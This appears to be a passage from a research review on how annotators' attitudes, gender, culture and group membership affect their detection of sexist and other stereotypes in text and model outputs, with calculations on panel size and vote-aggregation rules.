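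An earlier pilot by four of the same five researchers found no link between attitudes and labels. The larger study is better evidence, but its agreement was low and its groups were small, so the two studies together leave the question open.

### Benevolent sexism and hateful tweets

Hettiachchi and colleagues had more annotators, 109 American crowd workers, and measured their hostile and benevolent sexism directly with a standard questionnaire. Workers with higher benevolent sexism scores flagged more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48) and agreed less with the expert's labels (−0.47). For hostile sexism, the correlations were weak (0.13 and −0.17).

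This fits the finding that authoritarian annotators flag more, since authoritarianism and benevolent sexism tend to occur together. Someone who believes that men should protect women may react strongly to an obscene insult aimed at a woman but have no objection to a text that praises women for being gentle.

Agreement with the expert is a poor measure here, however. About 64% of the labels in the yes/no task concerned tweets that the expert did not consider hateful, so a worker who never flagged anything would have agreed with the expert 64% of the time. People who flag less automatically do well on this measure. The published averages make it possible to estimate what each group caught and what it flagged wrongly, assuming that all groups saw a similar mix of tweets:

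| Workers | Tweets flagged | Agreement with expert | Hateful tweets flagged (estimate) | Other tweets flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 29% | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| Right-leaning | 42% | 63% | 56% | 33% |
| Women | 42% | 63% | 58% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 65% | 45% | 23% |

Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert most because they raised few false alarms. They probably caught no more hateful tweets than right-leaning workers did, and perhaps slightly fewer. A team that hired them for their agreement with the expert might therefore miss more hateful tweets. Each worker saw only about five hateful tweets in this task, so the differences in the fourth column are uncertain.

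In the table, attitudes were the more consistent predictor, but gender did nearly as well on the yes/no question. On that question, the gap between women and men in how much they flagged was 11 percentage points and statistically significant, almost as wide as the gap between left and right. When the workers had six answers to choose from, the gender gap was no longer significant, while the political gap grew to 23 points. The result for gender also differs from the one in EXIST, where women and men flagged at almost the same rate.

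### Religious belief and Arabic tweets

Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *ArMIS*, had three people label 964 Arabic tweets as misogynistic or not: a woman who described herself as liberal in her Islamic beliefs, a moderate woman and a conservative man. The liberal woman flagged 32% of the tweets, the moderate woman 46% and the conservative man 44%. The two women's rates differed significantly, but those of the moderate woman and the conservative man did not. Almanea and Poesio take this as a sign that religious belief matters more than gender.

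But each category consists of one person, so the comparison can't separate belief from anything else about that person. The researchers recognised the need for more people and asked 32 others to label 11 particularly controversial tweets. Belief was again related to the labels and gender was not, but the direction had changed:

| Belief | One annotator each, 964 tweets | 32 annotators, 11 tweets |
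|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32% flagged | 80% flagged |
| Moderate | 46% flagged | 72% flagged |
| Conservative | 44% flagged | 39% flagged |

The liberal annotator flagged the least in the first study, but liberals flagged the most in the second. The studies used different tweets, which may explain part of the reversal, but the small number of annotators is a more likely explanation. The second study had only five liberals and three conservatives, and all three conservatives were men. Among the men, liberals and moderates both flagged 73%, so the result for men depends entirely on those three conservatives. The significance tests also treat every label as independent, although each person supplied 11 labels.

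The finding about gender is slightly firmer. Among the 24 moderates, the 13 women flagged 71% of the tweets and the 11 men 73%.

### Noticing bias in a system's output

*Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to the task of judging model outputs. Its 280 participants, from the United Kingdom, the United States and India, saw grids of nine pictures and gave keywords to describe them. They learned only afterwards that the pictures were Google results for searches such as "smart person", which returned mostly men, and "warm person", which returned mostly women. They then rated how objective the results were, without being prompted to think about gender.

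Most of the 280 people saw no problem with the pictures. Seventy judged the "smart person" pictures not to be objective, 92 said the same of the "warm person" pictures, and 28 said it of the pictures for a neutral search, "hot air balloon".

People with higher benevolent sexism scores were less likely to question either set of pictures, even after the researchers accounted for country, age, gender and experience. For "smart person", each additional point on the benevolent sexism scale cut the odds of questioning the pictures by about half, which would reduce a 25% chance to 13%. Hostile sexism had no significant effect. Neither form of sexism predicted how people judged the pictures for "aggressive person" (mostly men) or "anxious person" (mostly women).

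Participants who had guessed the search words from the pictures alone also scored higher on average for both forms of sexism. They may have looked at a grid of men and immediately thought "smart", so the results later seemed accurate to them. Greco and colleagues suspected a similar effect among annotators of the Italian texts.

The question about objectivity only indirectly measures whether someone notices gender bias, since a person might call the pictures subjective simply because nobody can see whether someone is smart. Gender also played a part in the ratings for "warm person", so attitudes were not the only predictor. But this is the best evidence available for the concern about Sara's story. Benevolent sexists questioned flattering stereotypes least often, and a polite language model seems most likely to write that kind.

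### How attitudes interact with the text

Annotators higher in benevolent sexism flagged more hateful tweets but fewer flattering pictures, so the effect of this attitude seems to depend on the material. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such interactions between annotators' traits and the text in four datasets of English posts that people had rated for hate speech, toxicity or offensiveness. They used a model to screen up to 5,264 possible effects of annotators' traits, text features and combinations of the two, and discarded those that were small or uncertain.

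In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. One was POPQUORN, where Pei and Jurgens had reported effects of annotators' backgrounds. Maurer and colleagues think the results may differ because their model, like the one used for the EXIST tweets, includes a separate term for each annotator.

Combinations of traits and text features were more common. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In a dataset with 4,309 annotators, women seemed to rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. Averaging over all comments could hide this difference, because most comments contain no such slur.

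To see which effects would recur with new people, the researchers split the 4,309 annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The moral value of *care*, meaning how much importance a person attaches to protecting others from harm, was the only annotator trait that had a clear effect by itself in both halves.

In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of an annotator's toxicity rating were whether they thought the comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. These attitudes predict the rating well because they are nearly the same judgement as the rating itself. A team also can't use them to recruit annotators, because people form them only after reading the output.

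### Whether to recruit annotators by attitude

Attitudes have predicted labels somewhat better than demographics have, but these studies don't support choosing annotators by their attitude scores. A team that wanted to catch more stereotypes wouldn't know whether to choose annotators with high or low benevolent sexism, because the results from the tweets suggest high scores and those from the image searches suggest low ones. The image searches are more like ordinary model output, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with text from a language model.

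Selecting by attitude would also let a team decide the result in advance. In the British study, the predicted share of flagged posts ran from 8% to 97% depending on a woman's attitude scores. A company that wanted its model to look harmless could recruit people who think that women are easily offended, and a critic could recruit people who disagree. Even a well-meaning team would have to decide which attitudes to select for, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that people who commission the work bring their own biases to that decision.

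Collecting annotators' attitudes also raises privacy concerns. The authoritarianism questionnaire includes questions about premarital sex and God's laws on abortion, which are intrusive for someone applying for an hour's work. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives special protection to information about religious beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. Removing names doesn't always protect annotators' privacy in a small pool. Only one of the 43 British workers was Black, so anyone who knew that this person had taken part could find their answers in a published table that listed ethnicity.

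Applicants could also work out what the team wants to hear, because the neosexism statements are transparent, and those who need the job may hide their views. The order of the questions matters too. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked their demographic questions last because earlier research had found that asking them first can influence later answers. Questions about attitudes could well have the same effect.

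A team can avoid most of these problems by asking about attitudes after the labelling, making the questions optional with no effect on pay, and using the answers only to check the result. One short scale would be enough, and for polite text the obvious choice is one that measures benevolent sexism. If annotators with high and low scores flag very different shares of the outputs, the team should report both figures.

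If annotators are supposed to apply a written standard, a trial on outputs with known answers is a more useful way to select them. It directly measures missed stereotypes and false alarms, whatever the annotator believes. The trial should include flattering stereotypes as well as insults, because an annotator who catches every insult may still miss the stereotype in a story that praises women for their patience. If the team wants to know what the public thinks, it shouldn't reject anyone for their answers, since that would remove the differences of opinion it wants to measure.

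## Which stereotypes does a narrow pool of annotators miss?

A trial on outputs with known answers tests only for stereotypes that somebody has already thought of. If the people who write the trial and the people who take it have similar backgrounds, they may have a *shared blind spot*, meaning that they all overlook the same kind of stereotype. Hiring more annotators with similar backgrounds won't reveal the stereotypes they miss.

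One way to look for a blind spot is to have *in-group annotators*, who belong to the group a text is about, and people outside that group label the same outputs, then compare what they flag. For most kinds of stereotype, the evidence is weaker than such a comparison and consists of examples of the stereotype or reasons to expect that people will overlook it.

### In-group and out-group annotators

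In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared how members of a group and outsiders judged a language model's conversations about that group. In each conversation, a tester had tried to get the model to produce hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes about a particular group, such as women or Black men. The researchers normally sent each conversation to annotators from that group, but they also gave some to outsiders. The annotators, who all lived in the United States, said whether the model had definitely or probably broken the rule against such content.

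| Rule | Flagged by in-group annotators | Flagged by out-group annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The 39% is doubtful because it is lower than both of the rates it should combine, so the first two rows are more reliable. In-group annotators clearly flagged more hate speech. For stereotypes, the gap of 3 percentage points was not significant, and a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true gap could be anywhere from 10 points in the same direction to 4 points in the opposite direction. The groups were defined by race, gender or both, so the result doesn't specifically measure how women judge stereotypes about women.

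In-group and out-group annotators flagged similar numbers of conversations, but Weidinger and colleagues found differences in what they flagged after reading a sample of their written reasons. In-group annotators more often flagged flattering stereotypes and conversations that referred to the group only indirectly. Out-group annotators more often flagged conversations in which the user said something prejudiced and the model did not object. They were also more likely to excuse a model that had added a disclaimer.

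If these differences roughly cancel out, two panels could each flag just over 40% of the conversations and still disagree about which ones. Both kinds of annotator read the same 17% of the conversations, so the researchers could have checked how often they agreed, but they published only the overall rates.

### Flattering stereotypes and indirect references

The finding that outsiders missed flattering stereotypes comes without counts, but there are good reasons to expect that result. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, point out that a claim such as "women need to be protected" has no obvious negative meaning, so annotators may not see it as harmful. Other claims, such as that women are naturally more nurturing than men, sound like biology. People also avoid calling a statement sexist if they agree with it, because that would make them sexist too.

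These reasons apply to anyone who holds the belief, whatever their gender. They are consistent with the image search experiment, where people with higher benevolent sexism scores were less likely to question flattering results. A pool that is half women can therefore still be too narrow if its members share the belief.

A flattering stereotype can also carry a criticism. Cercas Curry and colleagues give the example of Asian people in Western countries, who are stereotyped as high achievers but also as lacking social skills. An annotator who knows only the first half of that stereotype will mistake it for a compliment.

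An indirect reference to a group never names it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that everyone on her team is a woman and asks how to run meetings, and the reply includes two paragraphs on gossip and hurt feelings. A woman who has heard this advice before might recognise the stereotype at once. But if the researchers show annotators only the reply, even she will see ordinary management advice. Changing the pool won't fix cases like this, because annotators need to read the question to notice the stereotype.

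### Stereotypes about men

In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. One Nigerian viewer wrote that he enjoyed a film and almost cried, "but hard man no dey cry" (a tough man does not cry). The comment is cheerful and about the writer himself, so an annotator could easily overlook the stereotype. At least two of the three Nigerian annotators labelled it negative, in line with guidelines that listed "Real men don't cry" as an example.

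There is some evidence that readers agree less about stereotypes of men in model-written text. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, three annotators chose the more stereotyped story from each pair of stories about Indian workers. They agreed more when the worker was a woman, and the researchers suggest that readers recognise stereotypes about women more uniformly.

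| Language | Character | Kappa | Pairs on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Female | 0.68 | 19 of 25 |
| English | Male | 0.61 | 19 of 25 |
| Hindi | Female | 0.76 | 22 of 25 |
| Hindi | Male | 0.62 | 19 of 25 |

The researchers didn't publish the last column, but it can be calculated from their kappas and overall agreement rates. It makes the finding look much weaker. In English, the annotators agreed equally often about women and men, and kappa is lower for men only because the choices about them leaned more to one side. In Hindi, the whole difference amounts to three pairs of stories. The annotators also had to pick a story from every pair, so the figures don't show how many stereotypes they would have noticed unprompted.

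A more basic difficulty is that readers can recognize some stereotypes only if they already know which one to expect. In the annotators' instructions, a male bus conductor who doesn't bother with small talk illustrates the stereotype of the emotionally detached man. A female data entry operator who finds the world overwhelming and is at peace at her quiet desk illustrates the stereotype of the fragile woman. To a reader who isn't expecting these stereotypes, both characters just seem withdrawn.

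Annotators who are used to thinking of sexism as aimed at women may not think of stereotypes about men. That could explain why the graduates at Microsoft Research India gave such a low score to the sentence about a man's boring room, though it is only one sentence. This doesn't show whether men would spot stereotypes about men better than women would.

### Stereotypes tied to one culture or language

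Some stereotypes depend on a phrase that outsiders don't know. An Indian commenter wrote in Hindi that girls' brains are in their knees, which means girls are stupid. An outsider with a literal translation could probably guess that this is an insult. "Man must hustle", from Nigeria, is harder to interpret. It might describe how hard life is, praise someone's effort, or set a standard for being a man.

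Koch and colleagues recruited three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria to label 3,200 comments. The annotators decided first whether a comment referred to gender, and then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. Agreement on the second question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.49 in Nigeria. For 306 Nigerian comments, at least two annotators agreed that the comment was about gender, but no two agreed on whether it was negative, positive or neutral. India had 14 such comments and Kenya had 42.

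Local people can also disagree about local phrases. One reason may be that nationality only roughly predicts what someone understands. The three Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba. None listed Igbo, which appears in about 7% of the comments, including the ambiguous phrase *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"). They could use a translation tool, but a translation may not convey the tone. Language can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Indian annotators mainly knew English, Hindi and Bengali, and they agreed well even though 11% of their comments contained Tamil.

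Nobody from outside the three countries labelled these comments, so the study can't show what outsiders would have missed, but its results for automatic classifiers offer a hint. The best of the trained classifiers scored 0.70 out of 1 on the second question when its training comments came from the same country, and 0.47 when they came only from the other two. Much of what it learned about how people talk about gender evidently didn't carry over. Human annotators may cope better because they can look up a phrase or ask a colleague, although the women in Kannauj had trouble with sentences that didn't fit rural India.

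### Women of a particular ethnicity or caste

Stereotypes about women of one ethnicity can differ from those about women in general. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences about people in New Zealand. One completion described a Māori labourer who was a single mother, then mentioned poverty. The researchers count this as a stereotype because it repeats a familiar New Zealand image of Māori mothers as poor and underpaid.

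Their three annotators were all men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, and one was Māori. All three rated the text negative, so an annotator didn't have to be a Māori woman to see that it was unfavourable. But the three gave the same label to only 96 of the 285 texts. People of the same gender and similar age and education can disagree a great deal, so low agreement doesn't prove that a pool is diverse.

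An evaluation can also miss such stereotypes if it reports results only for women as a whole. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped content about women and men, or about different races. But when they looked at race and gender together, the model did worse for some groups of non-White women than the separate results would predict.

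Annotators also disagreed about sympathetic fiction. One judged a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice acceptable, calling it "a story of resilience". Others thought that a story built on discriminatory stereotypes could spread them even if it ended well.

There is much less evidence on caste. In India a surname can indicate caste, so a model could give the cleaner in a story a surname common among Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and the doctor a Brahmin one. An annotator who doesn't recognise the names will miss the stereotype. In their guidelines, Koch and colleagues tell annotators to count attacks that combine gender with caste as negative, but they report no separate results for these attacks. According to the study of English and Hindi stories, its automatic measure doesn't capture caste stereotypes at all.

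### Stereotypes about non-binary people

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked three older models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2) to describe and tell stories about characters of different genders and sexual orientations. The texts about non-binary characters focused on hardship. One character "often felt misunderstood", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed them. Ostrow and Lopez object that such passages present pain as the most typical part of these characters' lives, even in invented stories.

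An annotator who reads one of these stories has little reason to flag it, because it is sympathetic and many non-binary people do have such experiences. The problem is that one story after another is about being misunderstood. Annotators could notice this if they read ten stories about non-binary characters together, but most evaluations show them one text at a time, so even a non-binary annotator might pass each story.

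The study shows that the stereotype occurs, but not whether people overlook it, because no annotators judged these stories. However, Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people which words society associates with each group. For non-binary people, the most frequent answers included "confused", "weird" and "lost". A general pool of annotators would therefore probably recognise the stereotype in a story that mocks a non-binary character as confused. It is unclear whether they would also notice a stereotype that consists of pity.

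### The case for lived experience

Cercas Curry and colleagues base their argument for recruiting in-group annotators on *standpoint theory*, which holds that people's position in society affects what they can know. A woman who has spent years being thanked for her patience while others got promoted can compare a text with those experiences. In their view, guidelines can't replace a lifetime of such experiences, so even trained annotators are largely competent only within their own experience. They cite an earlier study in which White annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism.

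This argument is in tension with the same paper's claim that a whole society shares its stereotypes. If it does, most men should recognise the common ones about women. Standpoint theory is more convincing for stereotypes that outsiders rarely encounter, or whose effects they don't feel. The results from Weidinger and colleagues fit this narrower claim. In-group annotators didn't clearly flag more stereotypes overall, but they seemed more alert to flattering and indirect ones.

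Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that people don't always recognise stereotypes about their own group, and doubt that anyone could work out which characteristics an annotator would need to catch every instance. A woman who has never worked in an office may see nothing odd in the story of Tom and Sara. Other women share the stereotype themselves, like the young women at the Lucknow workshop who made up stories about frogs.

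Since one in-group annotator can't represent the whole group, it helps to ask for reasons as well as labels. In the study by Weidinger and colleagues, two annotators rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the ratings were far apart, a third annotator, chosen by the same matching rule, read both explanations and gave a new rating. These third annotators usually found some merit on both sides. An annotator who alone notices something can therefore persuade another instead of being outvoted.

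### A miss or a difference of opinion?

Saying that an annotator "missed" a stereotype assumes that the text contained one. An annotator might read a story about a woman who is a born carer, understand it and see nothing wrong with it. Researchers who call this a miss are putting their own judgement above the annotator's. Likewise, some of the extra flags from in-group annotators could be false alarms.

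Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that this objection confuses offence with stereotyping. People decide for themselves whether a text offends them, but whether it contains a stereotype depends on beliefs that circulate in a society, which researchers can identify by asking people. For example, participants in Ostrow and Lopez's survey often said that society sees women as "emotional", "caring" and "nurturing". Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recommend asking about stereotypes and offence separately.

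This answers only part of the objection. A survey can establish that people associate women with caring, but annotators must still judge whether a particular story about one caring woman conveys the stereotype. They disagree on that judgement in the case of Tom and Sara.

People also disagree about whether an accurate statement can be a stereotype. In the study by Weidinger and colleagues, one annotator judged the statement that most Hispanic people identify as Roman Catholic acceptable because it was true. Some researchers hold that constantly repeating even a true association can reinforce a group's low status. But the annotator's view is reasonable, because a statistic about a group doesn't describe any particular member. Guidelines need to specify which view applies, or each annotator will decide alone.

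Another standard is evidence of harm. Ostrow and Lopez cite psychological research that links stereotypes of a group to how people feel about its members and treat them, including harassment and neglect. This research is a reason to count stereotypes even when no annotator on the panel minds them. It doesn't help much in judging a single output, because it concerns beliefs across a society. Annotators' own reports of harm are not a reliable substitute, because the men in the image experiments minded pictures that broke stereotypes more than pictures that reinforced them.

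Social norms also differ between places and change over time. If three well-informed Nigerians can't agree on whether "man must hustle" is a stereotype, there may be no right answer for an annotator to miss. It seems fair to say that annotators missed a stereotype when researchers have documented the belief in that society and the text clearly expresses it. In other cases, a team should report a disagreement and say who was on each side.

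### The strain on in-group annotators

Reading stereotypes about oneself can be distressing. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Many Koreans regard such people as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice and judging the results.

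The 20 participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply. They became more conscious of stigma, and their view of their group's standing worsened somewhat, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant began to accept the discriminatory outputs instead of contesting them. In an annotation project, that would make the labels less reliable as well as harm the annotator.

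The experience was also positive in some ways. Fourteen participants wanted more time, and the researchers report that taking part gave people a sense of agency because they were helping to protect others like them.

These results may not apply directly to gender stereotypes in ordinary model text. The participants had to provoke the hostile outputs as well as read them, and reading a polite story that stereotypes a woman as patient is probably less distressing. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, who might have found the task unpleasant too. But Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so participants in a project without such screening could react worse.

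The burden is heaviest for small groups. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 313 participants, of whom about 2%, or roughly six people, were non-binary. If a team sends every output about non-binary characters to those six people, they will spend far more of their time reading about their own gender than the women in the pool will.

Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time with full pay, and gave them a break, a debriefing and access to free counselling for a week. No participant reported lasting distress. A team can also reduce how much in-group annotators have to read by having other annotators label the crude insults, which most people recognise. In-group annotators can then concentrate on the flattering and indirect texts, where they seem to add the most.

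## How many annotators does each output need?

Flattering and indirect stereotypes are the hardest to notice, yet most panels have only three or four people. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, observe that projects usually choose this number by convention rather than measurement. None of the six Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny that Bazaid and Zubiaga compare reports more than three annotators per text. One gave each tweet to a single annotator, and another discarded every comment on which its three annotators disagreed. Simple majority is the conventional way to settle disagreements, and *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use it.

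How many annotators a team needs depends on what it wants to know. A developer who wants to find and fix stereotypes needs at least one person on each panel to notice them. Someone who wants to know what share of people would see a stereotype needs a reasonable sample of those people for each output. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is worse can use very unreliable labels if there are enough outputs.

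### Any flag or a majority

Suppose an output contains a subtle stereotype and each annotator has a 30% chance of flagging it, independently of the others. Under an *any-flag rule*, one flag is enough for the output to count as stereotyped, so the panel misses it only if everyone does. For a panel of *n* people who each flag it with probability *p*:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A majority vote gives very different results:

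| Panel | At least one person flags it | More than half flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 12 | 99% | 4% |

Under majority vote, adding annotators improves detection only for stereotypes that most people see. If each annotator has a 30% chance of flagging an output, a larger panel is less likely to reach a majority, because its share of flags tends to be closer to 30%. If the chance were 70%, panels of 3, 5 and 12 would catch the output 78%, 84% and 88% of the time.

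If a team hires more annotators to catch missed stereotypes but keeps the majority vote, the stereotype rate it publishes may fall, and the team could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

*Online Anti-sexist Speech* had three experts label each of 510 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and used the minority's label instead of the majority's. This rule preserves a lone dissenter's judgment, but applied literally to a yes/no question, it would also clear an output that two of three annotators had flagged. In the example above, it would catch the stereotype 47% of the time, compared with 66% for the any-flag rule.

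### What the extra flags cost

Annotators also flag outputs that contain no stereotype. If each does so 5% of the time, a panel of 12 will produce at least one false alarm on 46% of clean outputs. The table shows what this means for 1,000 outputs of which 100 contain a subtle stereotype:

| Rule | Stereotypes caught (of 100) | Clean outputs flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 3 | 66 | 128 |
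| Any of 5 | 83 | 204 |
| Any of 12 | 99 | 414 |
| Majority of 3 | 22 | 7 |
| Majority of 12 | 4 | 0 |
| At least 3 of 12 | 75 | 18 |

The true rate is 10%, but the any-flag rule with 12 annotators gives 51%, and a majority of three gives about 3%. Neither figure should be published as the model's stereotype rate. If the team uses the any-flag rule only to pick outputs for a second reader, that person has to reread 194 outputs with three annotators and 513 with 12, so with 12 the rule filters out only about half of the outputs.

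The rule in the last row, which requires three flags out of 12, is the most attractive. It catches more stereotypes than accepting any flag from a panel of three, with about a seventh of the false alarms. It costs four times as much, but it shows that a large panel becomes useful once the team sets a threshold between a single flag and a majority.

If a team knows its annotators' detection and false-alarm rates from outputs with known answers, it can also correct the published rate:

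true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

A single annotator in the example flags 7.5% of outputs, and (7.5 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5) gives the correct 10%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 6% and the team assumes 5%, the estimate rises to almost 14%. The correction also works only if the stereotypes in the test are as hard to see as the ones in the real outputs.

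### When only some people can see it

So far we have assumed that every annotator is equally likely to notice the stereotype. Suppose instead that people in group A notice it 80% of the time and people in group B only 10%, perhaps because those in group B don't know the phrase it depends on.

| Panel | At least one person flags it | More than half flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Bs | 27% | 3% |
| Twelve Bs | 72% | almost never |
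| One A and two Bs | 84% | 15% |
| Two As and one B | 96% | 67% |

One A annotator and two B annotators catch the stereotype more often than twelve Bs do, and it would take 18 Bs to match them. But the mixed panel's advantage almost disappears under majority vote, because at least one B must agree with the A.

The three-of-twelve rule also fails here, because one A and eleven Bs produce three or more flags only 26% of the time. A team that includes an annotator because she may notice stereotypes that others miss should therefore look at her flags separately, whatever rule it uses for the overall rate.

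A panel needs only one place to include an A if it recruits by quota, but many more if it recruits at random. If A's make up 10% of the population, a random panel needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they make up 1%, it needs 299.

The quota has to apply to each panel, because even a representative pool can produce mostly unrepresentative panels. If 10% of a large pool are As and the software assigns three annotators to each output at random, 73% of the outputs will have no A on their panel.

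The simulation in *NUTMEG* shows the same problem. Of its 150 artificial annotators, 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority, and each of 500 texts received five randomly chosen labels. At those proportions, about a third of the texts get no label from the minority. As the two groups disagreed about more of the texts, majority vote became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but remained accurate for the majority's. The *NUTMEG* method recovered much more of the minority's view but was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because some texts had too few minority labels. It can estimate a missing group's label from similar texts, but the researchers switched this off for real data to avoid adding more errors.

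Quotas can also divide the work unevenly. Suppose three of a pool's 30 annotators are As, and each of 1,000 outputs needs one A and two Bs. Each A then reads about 333 outputs and each B about 74. A single A per panel would still miss the stereotype 20% of the time. Two As would both miss it only 4% of the time, but each A would have twice as much to read.

### Annotators who miss the same things

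The arithmetic above mostly assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. When they share a blind spot, each new one adds less information. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of any two annotators correlate at *r*, the average of *n* annotators is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an *r* of 0.3, three annotators count as 1.9, twelve as 2.8 and a hundred as 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, so hiring more people from the same pool can't raise it above 3.3. Twelve more varied annotators, with an *r* of 0.1, count as 5.7, which is more than a hundred annotators with an *r* of 0.3.

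The formula describes the precision of an average, but correlation also weakens the any-flag rule. The *beta-binomial* is a standard model in which some stereotypes are easier to see than others. If each annotator flags 30% of stereotypes on average, raising *r* from 0 to 0.3 in this model cuts the chance that at least one of twelve annotators flags a stereotype from 99% to 79%. The 0.3 is only an illustration. A team can estimate its own *r* from outputs with known answers by checking how often its annotators miss the same stereotypes.

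### Where the figure of twelve comes from

The most specific recommendation for sexist text is 12 annotators, from *Social or Individual Disagreement?* (Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues, 2023). The researchers selected 210 jokes, written by people rather than language models, from Spanish tweets that an earlier project had labelled as prejudiced against women. About 77% relied on traditional stereotypes, such as that women are vain, gossipy or impossible to understand, and the rest mocked feminism.

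Seventy-six first-year psychology students, three quarters of them women, read all 210 jokes during a two-hour class. They said whether each joke was sexist and whether it was humorous, and rated how offensive it was from 0 to 3. Then they stated their political position and answered six questions measuring hostile neosexism (roughly, hostility to feminism).

Chulvi and colleagues drew 10,000 random panels of each size from 3 to 45 students and calculated the agreement (AC1) within each panel. Agreement varied widely among small panels and became more consistent as panels grew. This improvement slowed at about 12 students, where the researchers located the bend in the curve. They conclude that adding people beyond this point doesn't increase disagreement, and that disagreement therefore reflects social positions rather than individual differences.

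That conclusion doesn't follow, because agreement coefficients compare pairs of annotators, and two students picked from a random panel of 45 are no more likely to disagree than two from a random panel of three. Average agreement would therefore stay about the same as panels grew, even if every disagreement came from individual taste.

The position of the bend depends partly on the range of sizes tested, so the figure of 12 may reflect that range more than the jokes. One common method picks the point on the curve furthest from a straight line joining its two ends. The uncertainty of an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For a curve of that shape, the method picks 13 when the sizes run from 3 to 45 and 22 when they run from 3 to 100, whatever the texts are.

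It also applies to the agreement statistic for all 210 jokes together. It isn't the number of people needed to label one joke correctly.

#### Four perspectives

Chulvi and colleagues then asked how many annotators a panel needs to represent the different perspectives in the class. They divided the students by whether they scored above or below average on hostile neosexism, and by how readily they labelled the jokes sexist:

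| Hostile neosexism | Labels jokes sexist | Students | Agreement (AC1) | Share of jokes labelled sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Readily | 26 | 0.84 | 91% |
| Low | Less readily | 17 | 0.38 | 68% |
| High | Readily | 12 | 0.83 | 91% |
| High | Less readily | 21 | 0.49 | 76% |

(The last column is calculated from the published chance agreement.)

They repeatedly drew random panels and measured how closely the mix of the four groups matched the class. The same search for a bend gave 10, 11 or 12 annotators in 97% of the repetitions. This result describes the average mix and doesn't guarantee that a panel includes all four groups. With these proportions, a random panel of 12 has about a 20% chance of missing at least one group. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 people, while a quota could cover all four groups with four people.

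#### What attitudes changed

The 12 students with the lowest hostile neosexism scores agreed with each other more (0.78) than the 12 with the highest scores (0.60). A group of six low scorers and six high scorers reached 0.66, close to the 0.63 for the whole class. So a team that chose annotators from this class for high agreement would have picked the students least hostile to feminism.

However, much of the difference in agreement may come from how often students labelled jokes sexist. Every joke came from a collection already labelled as prejudiced, and students who call nearly everything sexist will automatically agree with each other. By the same calculation as in the table, the least hostile 12 labelled about 88% of the jokes sexist and the most hostile 12 about 81%. The pattern is clearer in the four groups, where agreement was high in both groups that readily labelled jokes sexist,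 whatever their attitudes, and low in both that didn't. Chulvi and colleagues interpret high agreement as a sign of a settled social position and low agreement as a sign of one that is changing, but the simpler explanation is that they had sorted the students by how often each one labelled a joke sexist.

The attitude score predicted labels only weakly. Its correlation with failing to recognise the jokes as sexist was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Of the 17 students who scored low on hostility but often failed to label the jokes sexist, 82% placed themselves on the left or moderate left. These 17 were more likely to find the jokes funny and rated them the least offensive. Someone who supports feminism can still excuse a stereotype because it appears in a joke.

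#### Why twelve isn't a general rule

The set contained no harmless jokes, so the study can't show how many false alarms 12 annotators would raise. Chulvi and colleagues acknowledge that all the annotators were psychology students in the same year. A more varied pool might contain perspectives that none of them held, and a random panel of 12 would often miss the rarer ones. The jokes were also fairly blunt, so the study doesn't show how many people it would take to notice subtler stereotypes, such as a story that has Tom handle the budget and Sara look after the guests.

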